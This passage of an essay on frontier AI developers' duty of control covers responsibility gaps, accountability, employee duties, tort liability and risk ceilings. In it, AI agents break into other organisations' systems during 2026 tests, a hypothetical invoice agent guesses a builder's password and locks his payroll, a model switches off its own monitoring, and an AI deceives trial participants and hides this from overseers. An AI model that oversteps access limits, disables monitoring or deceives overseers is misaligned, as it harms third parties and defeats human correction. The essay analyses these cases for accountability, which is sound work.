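AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates how automated systems affect people, thinks the debate has the wrong focus. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. They want more work on discrimination, election misinformation, the spread of data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI.

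Loi and colleagues object in part to the argument that even a tiny chance of a catastrophe affecting countless future generations can outweigh any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. They call this false precision, because the probabilities are personal judgements about events with no precedent. That is a reasonable criticism of some arguments for AI safety, but it does not affect a duty that comes from exposing people to danger without their consent. The hospital whose servers an agent might attack exists now, and its claim against the developer is about its rights, which AlgorithmWatch wants people to take seriously. Loi and colleagues were writing in September 2025. A year later, Amodei was describing attacks by AI agents on real computer systems, so loss of control was no longer only a prediction.

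Loi and colleagues also complain that when people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to align it. This is a good point, and anyone who accepts a duty not to build some systems should agree with it.

Their most damaging criticism is that concern about distant catastrophe is convenient for companies. Losing control of AI would threaten a company's profits only in a catastrophe where profits no longer mattered. A company can also present its safety research as evidence of responsibility and avoid answering for harm it is doing today. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool that rejects qualified women. If the tool's developer can monitor, correct and stop it at any time, the developer has met the duty of control even while the tool keeps rejecting them.

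Developers therefore owe more than control, and a company can't make up for discrimination by being good at containment. But accountability for present harms also depends on control. Nobody can fix the hiring tool unless they can find out what it does and change it, and the records that help an investigator trace a runaway agent can also help a rejected applicant show why the tool turned her down.

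Archer and Suhendra (2026) object to the focus for a different reason. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, they deny that the best-known recent incidents involved rogue AI. They argue that language models extend whatever "plot" they have been given and cannot question whether it still makes sense, whereas a person in the same position would question the instruction.

Thoughtlessness may explain an agent's break-in better than rebellion does, but it makes little difference to the company's duty. The server's owner suffers the same damage whether the agent was pursuing its own goals or somebody else's. If agents cannot question their instructions, they need people who can question them and have the power to intervene.

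Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society, but they doubt that making models safe is enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue for a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences. The proposal builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it like a separate species.

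Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which gives resilience an important advantage over control. A careful developer can control only its own systems, while a hospital that can work from paper records for a week has some protection against everyone's systems, including those of careless developers and criminals. Resilience matters even more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot switch off other people's copies, so its last chance to control the model is when it decides whether to publish it.

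It is less clear whether resilience is still the most neglected defence. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience". But the pledge does not yet protect anyone, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can guard against the risks.

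None of this replaces the developer's duty. If a factory is leaking poison into a river, the town downstream would be wise to install filters, but the factory still has to stop the leak. Relying on resilience alone would also make the potential victims pay for their own protection. But the argument does show that developers owe some help with resilience. A company that finds its new model can break into hospital systems should warn hospitals in time for them to prepare, especially if it plans to release the weights.

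### Control by whom

If a company's systems do exactly what it tells them to do, the danger depends on who gives the orders. Rulers and company heads have always needed other people to carry out their plans, and those people sometimes refuse. Soldiers decline to fire on a crowd, or clerks leak a document. A million fully obedient AI agents would do neither. In Bradley and Saad's story, for example, OpenMind finishes making Emma safe and then prepares special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

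Before today's agents existed, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that pursuing large autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power and decision-making in "an engineering elite". They preferred AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. A duty that only required the engineers to keep control of their systems would not spread that power.

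This objection points to a gap in the definition of human control, which sets no limits on what the people in control may do. A company head who secretly trains a model to favour a political ally could meet the definition, and so could a security ministry that uses AI agents to track protesters, although neither answers to the public.

Control is accountable to the public when the people in charge follow rules they cannot rewrite on their own, when outsiders can find out what they have ordered, and when a court, regulator or legislature can overrule them. Government control does not guarantee any of these conditions, since a ministry can keep secrets just as a company can. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Claude shows why neither a state nor a company should decide alone.

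One possible solution is to build systems that refuse bad orders, which would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers and clerks provide. But this seems to conflict with human control, because people would then depend on the system's judgement, which might be wrong.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a model can refuse to act without resisting shutdown. It can decline to compile a list of protesters and still let people turn it off, as some companies' rules for their models already require. If a model mistakenly refuses a legitimate request, somebody has to do the job another way, but if it mistakenly resists shutdown, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. The duty therefore requires companies to ensure that people can stop a system, but not that the system obeys them.

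The power to correct a model is harder to make safe than the power to stop it. An engineer who can train a dangerous habit out of a model can also train out its refusal to spy on protesters, and the public may never find out. A company should therefore not let one person change what a model will refuse to do, and it should keep a record of such changes that outsiders can inspect. People can also abuse the power to stop a system, for example by cutting off a newspaper that depends on it. But an emergency may leave no time for consultation, so it makes sense to let people stop a system first and justify the decision afterwards. Changes to a model's refusals can usually wait for independent review.

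Developers still have a duty of control after these objections, but it requires less control over machines than critics assume and more accountability from the people who exercise it. A frontier developer must make sure that identifiable people can notice what its systems are doing, and correct or stop them in time. Those people must answer to someone outside the company who can overrule them. The developer must not build a system that it could control only by seriously wronging the system, and it must answer for any harm its systems do while fully under control.

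## Who holds the duty: the company, its staff, its customers

A frontier developer employs thousands of people and sells its models to other businesses, which build products for their own customers. When an AI agent harms a stranger, each of these parties can blame another, and some philosophers have thought that none of them might be responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The worry takes its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. Matthias argues that responsibility requires control, because people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose how to act. When a machine works as its maker specified, the operator controls it and is responsible for the results. When it has a fault, the maker is responsible. The maker transfers control to the operator through the manual, which describes how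 the machine will behave. A candle needs no manual because everyone knows how candles behave, so someone who burns down a house with one is responsible unless a fault, such as the candle exploding, caused the fire.

Matthias thinks machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find the faulty one, but someone who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and has to infer it from tests. A system that keeps learning in use changes after those tests, and because it learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable. An agent also acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not hear about a fault until much later.

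One of Matthias's examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. In his hypothetical, an advanced version learns that galloping saves its battery, and it gallops into a small child. Sony did not program the gallop, and the child's parents only switched the robot on. If neither could have predicted the accident, perhaps neither is responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody can justly be held responsible for the harm.

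However, people can be responsible for things they no longer control, as the earlier drunk driver example showed. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, add a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure but chose to drive knowing one might come. An officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians. Neither person needs to foresee the particular harm to be responsible for it. Similarly, everybody knows that a self-driving car could hit a cyclist, even though nobody can predict which one.

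The same reasoning applies to the robot dog. Sony might not have predicted the gallop, but a company that sells a robot able to change its own gait should expect it to collide with people. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the maker of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls that "a different point", but it is the main point for a company deciding whether to release an AI model.

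Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there can still be a gap in responsibility where nobody could have foreseen the harm. But companies can use that excuse less and less. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so no frontier developer can now call that kind of accident unforeseeable.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. A gap is supposed to exist when blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. So blame can't be fitting when nobody can be blamed.

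This argument may be valid, but it will not satisfy the injured child's parents, who learn only that blame was not fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more helpful when they explain why people think they see gaps. Some harms are just accidents. In other cases, people consider only the "operators" who were directly involved and forget the "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. People also reason that somebody would be to blame if a human had done the same thing, but a machine with no grasp of morality is more like a young child, whom nobody would blame.

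### Why the duty survives

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when an agent has too little control to keep the risk to others acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely. Whoever builds or oversees a machine has a duty to close its control gaps, whether or not anyone could be blamed for a particular accident.

They describe four ways to do this. The builders could let people supervise and correct the machine, or give it a moral understanding of its own, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They could also reduce the control the machine needs, by adding safety barriers or by restricting where it operates. For example, if an agent can make payments from a bank account, the bank can have a person approve each one, or it can stop the agent from making payments.

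Matthias's argument is about blame for a particular event, and it gives no reason to doubt this duty. If anything, it makes the duty stricter, because a company that cannot predict what its system will do has more reason to keep it under control.

### Whether a company can hold a duty

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare autonomous machines with organisations. People make both, and both can act in ways that none of those people chose. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group's procedures can lead it to a decision that no member supports.

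Suppose a company's rules allow it to release a model only if the model is secure against theft, its monitoring works and its safety tests are complete. Each of the three directors believes a different condition is unmet. The board votes on the conditions separately, and each passes by two votes to one. The company then releases the model, although every director believes the release breaks the rules.

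If the release causes harm, each director has something of an excuse, because each voted honestly and lost the vote that mattered to them. The philosopher David Copp argues that when every member has an excuse but it is implausible that nobody is to blame, the organisation itself must be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks doubt this. They argue that an organisation that cannot respond to moral reasons is no more open to blame than a machine, and that the members' excuses can often be traced to an enabler. Here the enabler would be whoever designed the voting procedure, or the directors themselves if they could have changed it.

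The duty of control does not depend on which side of this argument is right. Even if a company is only a set of people following rules, those people can do things together that none of them can do alone, such as shut down a data centre or withdraw a model from every customer. The company also outlasts its staff. In the invented company with the night-time agent, the engineer changed teams in April, so nobody would have had the duty in May if it had belonged only to the engineer.

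A company can act only through people, so its duty has to create duties for them. Otherwise everyone can avoid accountability by saying the company is responsible, which is one reason to name a person for each important decision. Directors have the greatest duty, because they decide how the organisation works. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of an organisation that grows quickly but keeps an outdated management structure. When bad management like this puts staff under too much pressure, the staff may have an excuse for their mistakes, and the managers are to blame.

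List thinks society should permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structure makes them fit to be held responsible. By that standard, a company in which nobody can stop a training run should not be training frontier models, even if its engineers are excellent.

### What passes to customers

Matthias's point about operating manuals suggests that a developer can pass a task to a customer only if the customer gets the knowledge and control needed to carry it out. Terms of service that make the customer responsible for the agent's actions provide neither.

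Much of the duty passes to deployers. A bank that uses an agent decides which accounts it can reach, which actions need approval and who watches it. The bank also knows what normal activity looks like on its own systems, and the developer doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore ask a hospital in Manchester or a factory in Gothenburg the same questions they ask a developer, including who can stop the system. They expect any harm to occur first at the organizations using it.

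Other tasks have to stay with the developer because nobody else can do them. Only the developer can test a model before anyone else uses it, and, unless it publishes the weights, only the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it from all users. The developer may also be the only one able to spot a pattern of misbehavior, because if an agent misbehaves once at each of fifty companies, each company may dismiss it as a glitch.

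Lauwaert and Oimann consider the user the most obvious person to hold responsible, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car. That seems right for a commander, who should know what the weapon can do, but harsh for someone who pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant. They also say that most people would hold a soldier less responsible for killing the wrong person if a defective drone had supplied the information. AI customers depend on the developer's information in the same way, so a developer that hides a worrying test result cannot pass responsibility for what follows to its customers.

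### An example with four parties

Suppose company A trains a model. B, a software firm, uses it to build an agent that collects unpaid invoices, and sells the agent to C, a plumbing business. C's owner tells the agent to recover £8,000 from D, a builder, by Friday. D ignores the agent's emails. On Thursday the agent guesses the password to D's accounts system and tries to approve the payment itself. This locks the system, so D cannot pay its forty employees on Friday.

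A's tests had shown that the model sometimes gets around access controls when it has a deadline. A should have tried to correct this, told B about it and kept the ability to suspend the model. B knew the agent would be chasing money, so it should have blocked the agent from other companies' systems and given C an easy way to stop it. C knew the least but chose the task, and should have heeded any alerts.

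The blame changes with the facts:

- If A warned B, and B removed a safeguard to make the product faster, B is mostly to blame.
- If A never ran the tests, its ignorance is no excuse, because nobody else could have run them before release.
- If C saw an alert on Wednesday and told the agent to carry on, C shares the blame.
- If all three took every sensible precaution and nothing suggested that the model might do this, perhaps nobody is to blame.

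Even in the last case, A, B and C must all act on Friday. C has to stop the agent, B has to block the same behaviour for its other customers, and A has to find out whether other products built on the model behave the same way. All three also owe D an honest account of what happened.

None of the three companies has a smaller duty because the others have duties too. B's failure to restrict the agent does not excuse A from testing the model. Lauwaert and Oimann describe the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say how responsible each one was. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. With AI products, it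 is likely to be far more common than a true responsibility gap. Courts may divide the compensation differently from the moral blame.

### Open-weight models

Now suppose A publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then retrain the model to remove its refusals, and A can't see what they do or recall their copies.

A keeps part of its duty after people download its model. They can alter or stop their own copies without asking A, so they have more control over those copies than ordinary customers would. By the test for customers, much of the duty should pass to them, and it does when a competent hospital runs the model on its own servers. But nobody who downloads the model gains control over all the copies, and A cannot transfer a duty to protect the public to people it knows nothing about, some of whom will be careless or malicious.

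Rosenbacke and colleagues say that when a decision is irreversible, people have meaningful control only if they can prevent or constrain it before the point of no return. For an open-weight model, that point is publication, so the developer has to meet its duty of control in full beforehand. A case for safety that depends on monitoring users or withdrawing the model in an emergency cannot justify publishing the weights.

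The developer also has to test versions of its model that strangers could make by removing the refusals and attaching better tools. It needs a margin for error too, because people will discover capabilities that the tests missed. Once it has published the weights, it can respond to such a discovery only by issuing a warning, whereas it could change a model that ran on its own servers.

This still allows some open-weight releases. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that reducing the danger can close a control gap. A small model that translates recipes, for example, needs almost no control after release. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers study a model and makes its users less dependent on one company, which matters to anyone worried about concentrated power. But if a developer cannot show that the risk would be acceptable even if nobody could ever recall the model, it should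 keep the weights private and offer access through its own servers.

Some duties continue after publication. A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw should warn users and likely victims, publish a fix and take the flaw into account before its next release. These steps do not make up for inadequate testing, because the people running the most dangerous copies are the least likely to install the fix.

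### What employees owe

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

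Giving up the shares suggests Coxon was sincere, but it does not show that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared the pressure to race would force it to "cut corners" later. A researcher who has seen a manager hide a test result has a more definite duty, which is to tell someone who can act on it, because perhaps nobody else will.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and says that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In the outlet's interpretation, the two disagreed about whether fear of less careful rivals is a good enough reason to carry on.

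Both may have chosen well, because their jobs were different. Coxon helped make models more capable. If he thought capabilities were growing too fast, then by his own reasoning his work was adding to the danger. Hubinger works on making models safe, and the world may need that work more if the danger is as great as he thinks. The distinction isn't perfect, since safety research can help a company release a model sooner, and a respected researcher's presence may reassure people who ought to be worried.

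Some people join a company while holding similar views. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He thinks that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race.

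This position is consistent if someone can reduce the danger more from inside the company than from outside. It is also easy to believe for bad reasons, since an employee's salary, shares and friendships make staying more attractive. Employees who stay to make things safer should decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell someone outside the company who will hold them to it.

A researcher who falsifies a safety test does wrong even if a colleague would have done the same. So when employees say, as they often do, that somebody else will do the work if they quit, this is a weaker excuse than it seems. Resignations do seem to have had a limited effect. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023, and those companies are still building AI. But Coxon's appeal also allowed for researchers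 who stay, asking them to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of putting their heads down.

More than a thousand employees did something like that in July, when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the day of publication, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

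Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising its benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz replied that the careful wording allowed more people to sign. That is a good defence of the letter, but it does not show that signing was enough. The signatories asked the government to act but asked nothing of their employers. A junior engineer may be unable to do much more, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and they have the power to change what their companies train. Senior employees may also have the strongest reasons to act. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that they are the most concerned.

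Employees of every rank should refuse to conceal a serious danger, though a contract can make that difficult. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in 2024 current and former staff said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies. An employee can reasonably promise to keep trade secrets, and should not publish instructions for breaking into a hospital. But a hospital at risk never agreed to the employee's silence, so the contract cannot cancel the employee's duty to warn it.

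## How much care is enough

A frontier developer could always test a new model for another week, but at some point more testing would be a waste of time. Law and engineering have several ways of deciding when a company has been careful enough, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

### Reasonable care

The usual legal standard is reasonable care. A company is negligent if it doesn't take a precaution that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts consider the foreseeable risks, how bad the harm could be, and how burdensome the safeguards are. The injured person has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the injury, according to a California Legislature analysis of a bill on AI.

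The American judge Learned Hand (1947) reduced the standard to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose in New York Harbor. One barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

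In Hand's formula, P is the probability of an accident, L is the loss it would cause and B is the burden of preventing it. The owner must take the precaution if B is less than P multiplied by L. P is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour, so the same barge may need an attendant one day but not another. Hand also put a limit on B, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI. In that paper, B includes the cost of human oversight, content filters, or a rule that stops an agent from creating certain other agents. An unwatched agent is much like the Anna C, because people who could help may be nearby but not know that anything is wrong.

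A company cannot defend itself just by showing that its rivals are equally careless. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand found the owners of two tugs at fault for not equipping them with working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the same lesson to AI, arguing that accepted practice already requires a developer to document its tests and to have a plan for halting a system that proves too risky, even though many developers did not appear to have such a plan.

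### The price of six weeks

Suppose a developer earns $17 billion a quarter and has a new model ready. Its safety team wants six more weeks to find out why the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. Losing all revenue for six of the quarter's 13 weeks would cost the company about $7.85 billion. The delay would cost less than that in sales over those weeks, because customers would keep paying for the older models.

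Suppose too that the failure the team fears would do $300 billion of damage. Dividing $7.85 billion by $300 billion gives 2.6%, so the company has a duty to delay if delaying would lower the probability of the disaster by more than about 2.6 percentage points. It would have to delay if that cut the risk from 5% to 2%, but not if it cut the risk only to 3%.

To do the same calculation for the death of everyone alive, we need a dollar value for a life. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, says in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that American regulators use roughly $10 million. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. The company then has a duty to delay if doing so lowers the chance of extinction by just one in ten million.

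| Harm if the model fails | Cut in probability needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 78 percentage points |
| $300 billion | 2.6 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.8 percentage points |
| Everyone dies ($80 quadrillion) | about 1 in 10 million |

Nearly all of these inputs are assumptions. I chose the revenue, the length of the delay and the $300 billion, and nobody knows how much six weeks of work would reduce the risk. Regulators use the $10 million figure for small risks to Americans, and human extinction is a very different case. Weil, the American law professor whom Filan was interviewing, says that courts tend to award less than $10 million for a death, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. The $7.85 billion also leaves out anything users lose by waiting, such as a medical discovery that arrives six weeks late, and any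 customers who leave for good.

Even so, the arithmetic helps check claims that sound extreme. Weil tells Filan that a developer facing a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should wait six months for better safety tools. For the company in the example, six months' revenue is $34 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $80 quadrillion has an expected cost of $80 billion. So the wait is worth it if the new tools would remove at least a little under half of the risk.

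### Where the formula strains

The formula works well for barges because harbour masters have seen many barges break loose. There is no comparable record for frontier models, so the result depends on whose guess is used. Suppose one executive puts the chance of the $300 billion disaster at 10% and thinks the delay would remove a third of that risk. The delay then saves an expected $10 billion, and the company should wait. If a colleague puts the chance at 1%, the delay would save an expected $3 billion at most, even if it removed the risk completely, and the company should release the model.

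*Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's own predictions of risk could supply the missing numbers. That might help in ordinary cases, but if a model is hiding dangerous behavior, its predictions are poor evidence of how dangerous it is. Companies may also claim uncertainty only when it suits them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict the benefits of AI when their lawyers will say that the harms were impossible to predict.

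The test is hard to apply to extinction because almost any delay passes it. If a developer can lower the risk by one in ten million in six weeks, it can probably do so again in the next six, and nobody can measure changes that small. The answer also depends heavily on whether future people count. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10 million billion future humans. Counting them at $10 million each would lower the threshold from one in ten million to about one in 13 trillion. Häggström now considers future generations an "impractical detour" in this argument, because the people at risk include everyone alive today.

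The formula also treats a permanent loss as merely a large one. If the company waits and the model turns out to be safe, the company loses some money but can still release the model. If it releases a model that escapes and nobody can stop, it can't go back and choose to wait. Neither B nor L includes the value of keeping that choice open.

Finally, a company cannot pay for harm on this scale, and that changes its incentives. According to Weil, insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life would cover about 1,000 deaths. Suppose the developer could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. A risk of 2.6% then costs the company at most an expected $2.6 billion, while other people face an expected loss of $7.8 billion. A company that considered only its own losses would refuse a delay that removed the risk at a cost of $7.85 billion, or even at half that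 cost.

### Paying however careful you were

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are someone blasting dynamite and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and Weil wants them to apply it to frontier AI.

One reason is that courts ask narrow questions about negligence. Weil (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Liability* that if an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts likewise to check only whether an AI company used well-established safety practices. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, adds that declining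 to build or deploy a system does not count as a reasonable precaution under current American law. The six-week delay may therefore be easier to defend on ethical grounds than in court, unless the victim can name a particular test that the company skipped.

Under negligence, some victims might also get nothing. Weil describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user could not reasonably have noticed, and the victims may be unable to identify anything the developer should have done differently.

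The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove negligence. One argument for the law is that the evidence they would need for that is usually inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or that significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to smaller firms. Victims of lesser disasters would still have to rely on other law, so a hospital with $20 million of ruined equipment would probably be no better off.

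Strict liability spares courts from deciding how much alignment research was reasonable. It also gives companies a reason to invent better precautions, whereas a company liable only for negligence can stop once it has adopted the standard ones.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give liability a smaller role, and by Weil's account they worry that the strict version would hinder innovation. There is something to this. A company that pays for all the harm it does but collects only part of the good may abandon a project that would have helped people overall. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should reward the good directly, through grants and prizes, instead of letting companies leave strangers to bear the damage. That seems fairer to the strangers, though it relies on governments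 to pick the right projects.

Some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might deceive and coerce people into taking part, then hide this from its overseers. Suppose a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all, and the court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each. A company expecting such awards would have to take the catastrophe into account while it could still prevent it.

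American courts would find this hard to accept. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times the actual harm. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. The award also has to reflect how rarely near misses reach a court. If only one such risk in ten leads to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award gives the company an expected payment of just $200 million. Someone also has to estimate the 0.2%, though Weil points out that a jury would know more than a regulator did beforehand, because by then the system has failed in a particular way.

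Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with the capabilities of their models. A company could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover or raised the capital to insure itself. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, by contrast, requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps what they owe beyond it. Weil thinks a cap makes no sense for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not an arbitrarily capable AI system.

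### Liability and regulation together

Amodei writes that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", in a passage of the November essay that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He stops short of strict liability because he thinks responsibility should depend on fault. He also thinks that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that liability is not enough without regulation.

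He is right that obeying a statute should not be a complete defence. Legislators write rules for the dangers they know about, and a developer may discover a new danger the week after a law passes. If the company could defend itself by saying that no rule mentioned the danger, it would have little reason to act on what it had found.

Others have proposed limiting developers' liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from liability for their customers' misuse of a model if the developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. That would at least give companies a reason to accept outside checks. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, required much less. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer with a public safety plan would be liable for a catastrophe only if it had caused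 the incident "intentionally or recklessly". Such a developer would owe victims nothing if it had merely been careless. Fortune also reports that the bill contained no means of enforcing the plan.

If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still wrecks a hospital's records, then under Amodei's standard nobody is at fault and the hospital bears the loss. It seems fairer for the developer to pay, since it chose to run the risk and stood to profit from it.

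The argument that liability is too weak by itself applies to whichever version a court uses. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei here, and says the incentives "do not line up". Weil, who is among the most hopeful about liability, accepts that it works badly if small accidents rarely come before big ones, because there are then few near misses to charge for. A company might also get better at preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil (2024) adds in *The limits of liability* that liability does not solve public good problems. For instance, a safety method that every developer can copy is worth far more to the world than to the company that pays for it.

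Ramakrishnan (2026) is more critical in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, offering a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for suing developers but calling liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Ramakrishnan stresses that society depends on developers to discover the risks. Liability could interfere with that, because a researcher who writes a memo about a dangerous behaviour also creates evidence for a future plaintiff, and a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to investigate. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to examine frontier AI before anything goes wrong.

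### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law is stricter than Hand's formula. In 1949 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner named Edwards, who was killed when an unsupported part of a mine roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable".

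The law does not define "gross." If it means ten times the expected benefit, the developer in the example must delay six weeks if that cuts the probability of the $300 billion disaster by at least 0.26 percentage points, instead of 2.6. This standard suits cases where the people who bear the risk are not the ones who save the money. It also makes the exact probability matter less, since a company can no longer skip a precaution because its estimated benefit falls slightly short of its cost.

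The "as low as reasonably practicable" standard applies to precautions one at a time and sets no limit on the risk that remains. A developer might adopt every safeguard the standard requires and still leave a 5% chance of catastrophe, because the science for reducing it further does not exist. That risk would be far too high even though the developer had met the standard.

### A ceiling on probability

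Nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical limits on the remaining danger. American and European aviation authorities expect any single failure that would bring down an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one in 10,000 chance per year of severe damage to a reactor's core. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than about one in 5,000 per year.

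In 2023, Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole, not from one company. Spread over a century, even the lower figure comes to about one in 1,000 a year, which is five times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people.

Häggström agrees that there must be some acceptable level of risk above zero. He would not object to a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance that a new model ends civilisation. Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of AI, and he calls this kind of limit a "Faust parameter". Häggström does not give his own limit.

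He warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every rival's model too. After 35 releases, each with a separate 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive. A ceiling therefore has to cover the total risk over a period, and the companies have to share it, as factories on the same river might share a limit on pollution.

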